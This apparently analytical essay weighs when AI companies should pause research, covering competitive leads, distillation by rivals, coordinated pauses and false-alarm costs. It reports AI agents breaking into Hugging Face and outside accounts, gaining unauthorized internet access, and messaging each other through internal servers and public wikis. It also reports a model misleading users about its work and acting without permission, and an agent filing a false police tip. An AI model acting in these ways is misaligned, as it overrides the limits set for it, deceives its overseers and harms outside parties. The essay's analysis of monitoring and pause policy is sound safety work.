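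### How long is the lead?

The shortest published figure for how long a lead lasts comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held it for 352 days before that, but no model since has held it for 100 days.

Seven weeks probably understates how long a company stays ahead, because a company's new model can replace its own older one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change at the top, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Counting unreleased models could raise or lower the figure. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, but rivals may have had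 unreleased models too.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. From January to May 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up once its score is close enough to the closed model's that the difference could be chance. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. The true gap may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

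Epoch AI found that China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

Most of these figures give the age of the leading model that a rival has just matched. A company planning a pause needs to know how long the rival will take to match its best model today, because a pause uses up that lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates both. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored about where American models had stood 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But on their recent trends, Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai would not match Mythos Preview until 8.6 to 8.8 months after its release. This forecast is uncertain, with a range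 of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months.

The lead also depends on the skill. Anthropic's Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later, but most of those benchmarks did not test hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

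A company that pauses its automated research would most like to know how far ahead it is in AI research itself, but the evidence on this is thin. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was already level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes experiments run faster, so Anthropic had almost no lead in that skill that it could give up by pausing.

### How much of it does a pause use?

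The table compares three gaps with the two pauses whose length OpenAI reported, 11 and 14 days, and with Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining. It assumes that all of the company's progress stops and that the rival's doesn't slow down.

| Gap | Length | Used by 11 days | Used by 14 days | Used by six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time a model holds the top score | 7 weeks | 22% | 29% | 86% |
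| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months | 9% | 12% | 35% |
| Time China would need if the US halted | About 1 year | 3% | 4% | 12% |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about half of the seven weeks. The real loss was smaller, because other research continued during both pauses.

Which row applies depends on who else pauses. A company that pauses alone has to worry about its nearest competitor, which is probably another American company with similar computing power, weeks ahead or behind. The bottom row, an estimate by the AI Futures Project, applies only if every American company pauses. So even if the US is a year ahead, that is little reassurance to one company deciding whether to pause by itself.

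Some safety researchers want the leading company to save its lead for a late pause. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a plan in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. A full two-week stop beforehand would use up 5% to 23% of that time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* allows for a wider range, from one to twelve months. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a hypothetical developer to scale up aggressively until AI has made its software research considerably faster, perhaps three times as fast, and to spend most of its safety effort until then on preparation. Afterwards, the developer might aim for a long coordinated pause, among other possible outcomes.

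A company with a one-month lead needs a very different plan from one with a twelve-month lead. But a company may not know how large its lead is, because its rivals also keep their best models secret.

### Does the rival need the leader?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. It would take longer than the lead suggests because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the US. If American companies stopped producing either, Chinese companies would have less to copy. China would then make 4 to 8 months of progress in a year, or a third to two-thirds of the usual pace.

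At that pace, if all the leading American AI companies halted for two weeks, their lead would shorten by only 5 to 9 days. But rivals could keep copying the models already in use, so they would probably slow down only later, and the American companies might lose nearly the full 14 days in a short halt.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to think that companies with less computing power depend on the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company that far behind could try to catch up by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. According to the essay, it probably could not invent methods faster than richer competitors. Reproducing a method still requires a new training run of perhaps three months, while the leaders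 keep advancing. Training on a stronger model's outputs might cut the computing needed several-fold, but that would not fully close a tenfold gap.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues instead that training on American models' outputs contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and scale. If that's right, Chinese companies would slow down less during an American halt, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is too long.

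SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, and others then work out what it did and close the gap. A company is therefore less likely to lose first place if it pauses for two weeks just after an advance than if it does so when its rivals have nearly reproduced that advance.

A company that pauses alone can expect little help from any of this. Its closest rivals have the computing power to make their own advances, and smaller rivals can copy another company. If it pauses only internal research and keeps serving customers, the smaller rivals can also keep copying the models it has already released.

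### Why competition makes waiting less valuable

Option theory usually starts with a firm that no rival can overtake. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Both would like to wait until it is cheaper, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt in June, the other does better by adopting in May, so the first should move in April. The first adoption date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than following. If going first brings little advantage, however, both firms may wait and adopt together.

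Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, showed how quickly the value of waiting shrinks as competitors are added. In one version of his model, *n* identical firms expand their capacity while demand fluctuates. The profit they require before investing, as a share of the cost, is

1/(*nε* − 1),

where *ε* is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. With *ε* at 2, a single firm waits until the investment is worth twice its cost. Two firms wait until it is worth 1.33 times its cost, and ten firms until it is worth 1.05 times. With many competitors, each firm invests almost as soon as it can break even.

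An AI company that pauses for a test takes a similar risk. In the earlier numerical example, pausing was worth 32.6 more than continuing. Suppose the pause adds a probability *q* that a rival takes the company's entire gain of 100. The company would otherwise collect that gain in the 73.6% of cases where the danger is absent and the test is clean, so the advantage of pausing falls by 73.6*q*. It disappears when *q* reaches about 0.44.

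The company's loss here is not necessarily a loss to the world, because patients get the same cure if a rival makes the same discovery safely. A company that counts every lost sale as a reason not to pause will therefore pause less often than the public would want.

Competition can also make firms wait longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that may each start research towards the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates, discoveries come at random, and only the first firm to succeed gets the patent. In some cases, one firm rushes to start before the other. In others, each firm holds back because starting would provoke the other to start too, and both wait longer than a firm without a competitor would.

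The large AI companies are already racing, so they won't hold back their ordinary research for fear of starting a race. That fear might still keep them from taking a new step, such as letting a model help build its successor as soon as the model finishes training. A company that currently waits two weeks before doing this might keep the delay if it expected its rivals to drop their own precautions as soon as it ended the delay.

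Rivals also lose less ground to each other when they respond to the same warning. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning without any agreement to do so. To the extent that the pauses overlapped and stopped similar amounts of work, neither company gained on the other.

### What if a rival would do the harm anyway?

A rival can also take away the main benefit of stopping. In the example, the test catches a real danger in 5.6% of cases, and stopping then prevents a loss of 1,000, which contributes 56 to the value of the pause. Now suppose that after the company stops, a rival causes the same loss anyway with probability *r*. The advantage of pausing becomes

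32.6 − 56*r*,

which reaches zero when *r* is about 0.58.

| Chance that a rival causes the same loss (*r*) | Advantage of pausing over going on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6 |
| 0.25 | 18.6 |
| 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 0.58 | About 0 |
| 0.67 or more | −5 |

Above about 0.67, the company would do better to continue even if the test raised a flag. The test therefore can't change its decision, and pausing would only lose it 5.

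Several rivals together can push *r* over the limit even if each is fairly unlikely to cause the disaster. If three rivals each have an independent 25% chance of causing it, *r* is 1 − 0.75³, or 0.578, and the pause is worth almost nothing.

The rival's disaster might come later, however, and the delay is useful if people prepare during it. Suppose *r* is 0.8, which would normally rule out the pause, but preparations during the delay would reduce the damage by 40%. The company should then use 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in place of *r*, and pausing is again better than going on, by 5.7. If the company has a long lead, its pause gives everyone else more time to prepare.

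A company may be tempted to overestimate *r*, because a high figure excuses it from stopping. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument on behalf of the whole country in September, saying "We can't pause" because China won't. But *r* can change. The warning that stops one company may persuade others to stop, and if they depend on copying that company's models, they will take longer to become dangerous if it stops. If every company assumes the others will be reckless, none of them stops, and their high estimates of *r* turn out to be right.

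### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how this reasoning can change a company's commitments. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise matters because a company that needs a new model to pay its bills can't credibly threaten to stop building one.

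Even the early versions made exceptions for rivals. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. Under a broader exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk, which corresponds to an *r* close to 1 in the example.

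Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it had a significant lead and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. The new version also separated the precautions Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that the company wouldn't have helped anyone by stopping its own training.

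Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign about society's preparedness. He also worried that without fixed thresholds to force a halt, danger could build gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

The new condition makes sense for a single company that takes its rivals' behaviour as given. A company with a short lead has less time to use before a rival catches up, and pausing is more likely to be futile. But if every company adopts the same rule, none of them will pause when the race is close. The top score changes hands frequently, which suggests that the race is often close. The old promise at least gave competitors a reason to expect Anthropic to stop.

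Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run in November 2026, nine months after weakening the promise. A company can pause without having committed to it in advance, but then its rivals can't count on the pause when they make their own plans.

### Pausing together

If rivals would make a lone pause futile, developers could agree to pause together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer would stop training and releasing it and similar models, restrict access to any already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be warned and do the same for their own similar models. They would resume only after the first developer had investigated the danger and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

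The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, a contract among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. Antitrust law is one of the main legal obstacles, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even with good motives. Having an auditor or other intermediary pass on the warning might reduce this obstacle.

Alaga and Schuett also advise developers to plan for pauses by deciding which other projects will use the spare computing power and by not promising release dates. Both steps would reduce what a developer loses by stopping.

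Even an imperfect agreement can make a pause worthwhile. In the example with three rivals, if an agreement cut each one's chance of causing the disaster from 25% to 10%, *r* would fall from 0.578 to 0.271, and the advantage of pausing would rise from almost nothing to 17.4.

The scheme does have to specify what counts as failing a test and which models are similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. Similarity matters because a developer can shift work to another model, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra and moved most of the computing power to its other models. Under the scheme, OpenAI would also have had to stop any similar models, and every other developer would have had to decide whether its best model resembled Astra. A developer that wanted to continue would have an incentive to say that its model didn't. Inspectors or protected whistleblowers could check this, but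 developers would have to let inspectors in only if they had agreed to do so.

The scheme also assumes that the danger lies in a particular model and that a test can find it. If companies were worried instead that research was accelerating too fast, they would need a different trigger, such as a limit on measured progress. To enforce it, they would have to let outsiders see their internal models.

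A coordinated pause keeps the leaders in the same order, but developers too far behind to have a similar model can keep training until they reach the level where the leaders stopped. If the pause lasts longer than the leaders' lead over these developers, at least one of them will reach that level before the pause ends, possibly with weaker safeguards.

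## What keeps spreading or doing harm during a pause?

A company that stops training still has the weights of its finished models, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on powerful enough computers. Customers still receive the models' outputs, which rivals can use for training. Other laboratories can still use the methods the company has published, and its employees keep what they know. If its agents have already broken into someone else's computers, stopping them doesn't undo the break-in.

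| What a pause leaves in place | Would an earlier pause have prevented the spread? | Can a later pause reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model at work inside the company | Yes, if it began before the model existed | Partly: the company can withdraw the model but still has the weights |
| Stolen weights | Yes, if it kept the model from existing until the company could protect it | No |
| Published methods | Only if the company also stopped publishing | No |
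| What employees know | Only what they would have learned from the halted work | No |
| Outputs that rivals have collected | Only if it delayed the model's release | No, but closing accounts limits further collection |
| Agents' actions on outside systems | Yes, if it began before the agents acted | Partly: owners can change passwords and delete posts, but not recall data that others have copied |

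### A cancelled release leaves the model

On September 28, OpenAI called off the October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) calls the decision a delay, while Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had abandoned the launch and gave no new date. In internal tests, the model handled complex jobs better than its predecessor. It also sometimes misled users about what it had done, or continued a task without asking permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The model still exists, and OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models from its base model, which is the product of pretraining, before the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

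Cancelling a release protects customers from the model's faults and keeps rivals from collecting its outputs, but staff can still use the model and thieves can still steal it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's "extremely high" standard is for models it ships to users. A model that falls short of that standard can still be useful for research inside the company.

If a company stops only a training run, agents built on its finished models keep working, and the state hazard of those models continues. Withdrawing a model ends the danger from its use. OpenAI withdrew the long-running model that had evaded its restrictions and kept it offline for months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. But OpenAI kept the weights and later brought the model back. Even if a company deleted every copy of a model, it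 would still have the data, code and people needed to train it again.

### Rivals can copy a model while its maker pauses

Rivals can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

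By October, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and reported much larger numbers of exchanges. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It also attributed more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

Alibaba's total works out to about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it could have collected another 23 million if Anthropic had paused training for two weeks while serving customers as usual. That is more than the three companies named in February had collected in total by that month.

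Outsiders can't check these counts, which come from a competitor of the accused companies. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations on September 8, but China called them unfounded. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival's model learned from them. Interconnects, for example, credits Kimi K3 mainly to Moonshot's own work.

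Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30. OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models this way. A month later, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, to train their latest models. If so, they copied from it within about two months of its release. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the report relies largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has independently published records to confirm it.

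The campaigns Anthropic reported targeted models already available to customers, so pausing training would not have interrupted them. A company can do more by blocking the copiers' accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. At Alibaba's earlier rate of 23 million exchanges in two weeks, that would leave between 230,000 and 2.3 million. But the safeguards may have moved some of the copying elsewhere, since sources cited by IBTimes UK said they pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI. Copiers also buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An AI company can't recall those records by closing an account.

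If a company stops using a model as a research agent but keeps selling it, rivals can still use it for automated research. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to work on model design and reinforcement learning environments.

### Does slowing the leader slow the copiers?

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project adds that the models and algorithms they could steal would also be worse. One objection is that a pause gives copiers more time to finish learning from the current model before a better one replaces it, and gives thieves more time to steal it while it is still the best available.

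How much thieves gain depends partly on whether the company improves its security during the pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company could finish a dangerous new model in three months but needs six to secure its weights properly. Until then, thieves have a 5% chance each month of stealing whatever models the company has. Without a pause, the new model would spend three months under weak security, with about a 14% chance of being stolen. If the company pauses training for three months but keeps working on security, the better security is ready when the model is finished, and the company avoids that risk. If it pauses without improving security, the new model faces the same monthly risk of theft, starting three months later.

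Even if the security work succeeds, thieves can steal the current model before it is finished, and the pause keeps that model at the frontier for three months longer. The company therefore accepts more danger from the theft of a weaker model in exchange for less danger from the theft of a stronger one.

The AI Futures Project thinks this exchange could favour pausing, because it judges that US companies are far from secure against theft by other governments. If a government could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it, racing ahead would gain little. Pausing while rapidly improving security might leave the US with a larger lead once such models exist. The argument is plausible, but public evidence of weight theft is thin. The campaigns described above collected outputs for distillation, which doesn't require the weights. A careful thief would try to leave no trace,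 so a shortage of known thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

Better protection for weights does little against distillation, because distillation uses a model's outputs, which customers can receive without access to the weights. A rival that depends entirely on copying will probably not get far ahead of the model it copies, so a pause by the leader would at most let it roughly catch up. A rival with strong research of its own can catch up and then move ahead.

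Published methods and employees' know-how also spread during a pause. A company that switches to safety research may publish results that help rivals build stronger models, since much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants companies to devote a required share of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the resulting findings and code, to discourage them from using that share to get ahead. It would exempt code that reveals a model's design and start with a share of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies used it all to make models more capable. Few employees are likely to leave over a two-week pause on full pay, but after a year without training new models, some might take their know-how to a rival.

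### What OpenAI's agents left behind

OpenAI shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could not undo what they had done. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to The Record. It found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but nobody could make the data private again once others had copied it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* also reports that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Anyone who downloads a public dataset may keep a copy after it is deleted.

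OpenAI kept finding more of the damage after the agents stopped. On July 29, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four outside services. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Not all of the 100 organisations were victims of the July attack. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity in training and evaluation, working backwards month by month from the attack. In some cases, agents got past security controls. Others involved what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as agents using public wiki pages as message boards. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that some of the websites belonged to governments and universities, partly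 because research tasks often send models to authoritative sources.

OpenAI could undo some of the harm. It found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to hosting sites under unlisted links. It had most of the images removed and was still working on the rest, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Owners of altered wiki pages can restore them, but only after they notice the changes or are told about them. In early October, OpenAI was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. The search for damage can therefore last much longer than the pause.

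An earlier pause would have prevented some of this. If OpenAI had kept its hacking evaluations off after July 5, instead of restarting them after rebuilding the server, those runs could not have led to the attack on Hugging Face. But a pause then would not have prevented the cases OpenAI found when it looked back at earlier months.

A pause limited to a company's strongest models can also fail to prevent harm from weaker ones. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Associated Press reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

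### The release date can be too late

OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack. It began training that model and several other research models in May and June 2026. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents on Artifactory, the internal server, on May 12. On May 26, an agent gained unauthorized internet access. Both events happened before the July evaluation, and neither involved a public release. A company that waits until release to decide whether a model is safe may already have let it cause harm in training or internal use.

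The latest safe moment to pause depends on the danger. To be sure that nobody steals a model's weights, a company has to pause before it creates them. To prevent a model from acting on outside systems, the company has to pause before it first gives the model tools that could reach them, which may happen during reinforcement learning. A company worried only about customers misusing the model or rivals copying its outputs can wait until just before release.

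Giving society time to respond to new models can conflict with making them harder to copy. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then probably release models to the public before using them for their own research. This would give society more time to respond, but it would also give copiers access to a model's outputs before the company's own researchers could use it.

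A company that acts before a model's first use also decides with less evidence, because nobody has yet seen how the model behaves when it can take actions. The company can get some of that evidence by stopping a training run partway and testing the checkpoint in isolation, before giving it any tools that could reach the outside world. But the checkpoint is a set of weights, so the company has to protect it from theft even if it never finishes the run.

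## What does a false alarm cost inside the company?

The earlier a company pauses, the weaker its evidence of danger and the more often it will pause when there is none. Such a false alarm halts research unnecessarily. The opposite error is a miss, in which the company carries on despite a real danger and allows harm that a pause would have averted. Managers who try never to make one of these errors will make many more of the other.

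### How strong does a warning have to be?

A pause is worthwhile when the probability of danger, *p*, is above *C*/*B*, where *C* is the cost of the pause and *B* is the harm it would avert. Below that threshold, the expected harm from continuing the research, *pB*, is smaller than *C*.

Weather forecasters use the same rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the shepherd boy, responding costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. So the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his cries could then be false, even if he judges the chances correctly.

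How often an alarm is right also depends on how common the danger is. Suppose a company regularly reviews its research agents, and the danger is real in 2% of reviews. Its alarm catches 90% of the real dangers and sounds wrongly in 5% of the other reviews. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 reviews, the company can expect:

| | Danger is real | Danger is absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 18 | 49 | 67 |
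| Alarm is silent | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or about 27%, because harmless reviews far outnumber dangerous ones. If a pause does 5 units of harm and prevents 100 when the danger is real, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The company should therefore pause at every alarm, even though nearly three-quarters of its pauses will prove needless.

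Over the 1,000 reviews, the pauses cost 335 and the two misses cost 200, for a total of 535. Ignoring every alarm would cost 2,000, and pausing at every review would cost 5,000. But staff will notice the 49 needless pauses more easily than the harm that the other 18 prevented.

### What if staff stop believing the alarm?

A needless pause may also make staff less willing to act on the next alarm. Call the cost of this lost trust *T*. The company pays it only when the alarm is false, so it should now pause when

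*p* > (*C* + *T*)/(*B* + *T*).

If *T* is 10, the threshold rises from 5% to about 14%, still well below 27%. The company should ignore the alarm only if *T* is about 30 or more. Acting on an alarm gains the company 21.9 on average, so *T* would reach 30 only if each needless pause made staff ignore about 1.4 later alarms.

A much smaller loss of trust can justify a stricter alarm. Suppose engineers adjust the alarm to catch 70% of real dangers and sound in only 1% of reviews where there is no danger. When it sounds, it is then right 59% of the time, and needless pauses fall from 49 to about 10. But it misses six dangers instead of two, which raises the total cost from 535 to 719. The stricter alarm is better only if the trust lost from each needless pause adds more than about 4.7 to the total.

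American tornado forecasters have made a similar trade. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they raised their threshold for warnings without becoming more skilful. As a result, they give fewer false alarms but are more likely to miss a tornado.

Roulston and Smith use a model in which people respond less often to warnings with a low threshold. In its simplest version, forecasters should wait for a probability of about 58% before warning people to take a cheap precaution, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. Such people act only when a warning is almost certain to be right, and forecasters can seldom give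 them one. By the same reasoning, a company whose staff already distrust the alarm would gain little by raising its threshold.

### Do people really stop responding?

The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The study didn't measure whether people ignored the warnings, and areas with more false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed.

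For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. When a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people took any protective action were about 18% lower, by the study's estimate. People's own impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did, so if false alarms discouraged them, they may not have been aware of it. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the sample responded.

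Most earlier studies found no such effect, and neither did a larger one that followed. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken action. Respondents estimated, on average, that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure in their counties was about 87%. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. But these are self-reports, and people may say they took shelter when they didn't.

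A laboratory experiment can rule out differences between counties. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the cry-wolf effect as moderate and gives the number of participants as 354.

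These studies suggest that many false alarms can weaken people's response, but a company can't use them to estimate how large *T* is. A company can show its staff what it found, whereas nobody tells households that a tornado warning was false, or why. But a research team may lose weeks of work to a false alarm, much more than the hour a household loses in the basement.

Air traffic controllers resemble a company's on-call staff more closely, because responding to alarms is part of their job. Researchers examined radar records for 497 alerts at five control facilities, each warning that aircraft were getting too close together. About 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore them. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of such alerts in en-route control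 were a nuisance. But controllers can usually check an alert by looking at the screen, while an engineer may have to read hours of an agent's actions.

Hospitals have a worse version of this problem, known as *alarm fatigue*. Bedside monitors give so many false alarms that nurses may respond slowly or turn the volume down. This is a useful warning for a company whose monitors flag thousands of agent actions a day, but it has little bearing on a pause that happens twice a year.

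Some factories have made stopping work routine. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station. Many industrial sites also let any employee halt a job that looks unsafe. This works only if managers don't punish workers for false alarms. An AI company could adopt the same practice for individual runs, but its staff would find a model's intentions harder to inspect than a mechanical fault.

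### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 for its most serious alerts works much like Toyota's cord. When OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies to all the work that OpenAI monitors in this way.

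The 30 minutes begin when the teams receive the alert. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. This would probably be quick enough to interrupt an attack that lasts several days, like the one on Hugging Face, but an agent can copy data or post a file in seconds.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If the alert had counted as critical, the rule would have required the on-call staff who let the June run continue to show that its suspicious traffic was harmless.

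Checking alarms before pausing saves money only if staff rarely dismiss a real one. Suppose that in the earlier example they correctly clear 40 of the 49 false alarms within 30 minutes, which saves 200 by avoiding needless pauses. If they also wrongly clear two of the 18 real alarms, the extra harm is 200, which cancels the saving. OpenAI's demand for conclusive proof makes this mistake less likely but leads to more pauses.

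OpenAI's August post doesn't give the share of alerts that are false. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that a related system, which watches customers' agents, can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. That system can stop a conversation without waiting for a person, which is reasonable when the customer can easily start another.

OpenAI applied a similar standard to a larger decision when it restricted work on Astra. It acted because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its critical level of hacking ability. A company can seldom rule out a danger completely, so this standard alone would justify pausing at almost any probability of danger. The standard is reasonable for stopping one run, where *C* is small, but it would be a poor rule for stopping all of a company's research.

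### A false alarm that nobody recognises

When a monitor flags one agent, engineers can usually find out what the agent did. If the alarm was false, they restart the run and adjust the monitor. After a few hundred alerts, the company has a good idea of how often the alarm is right.

A company that pauses because its research seems to be accelerating dangerously may never find out whether it was right. If it stops its research agents, improves its safeguards and restarts three months later without a disaster, the danger may never have existed, or the safeguards may have removed it. Such alarms are also rare, so managers have to estimate *p* by judgement rather than calculate a figure like 27% from experience.

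Staff may conclude that the alarm was false anyway. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although a wolf should follow only about one in 20 of his 5% warnings. Even after 14 independent warnings of this kind, there is a 49% chance that no wolf will have appeared. Managers can also make the opposite mistake and prolong the pause indefinitely, because no result would convince them that there was no danger.

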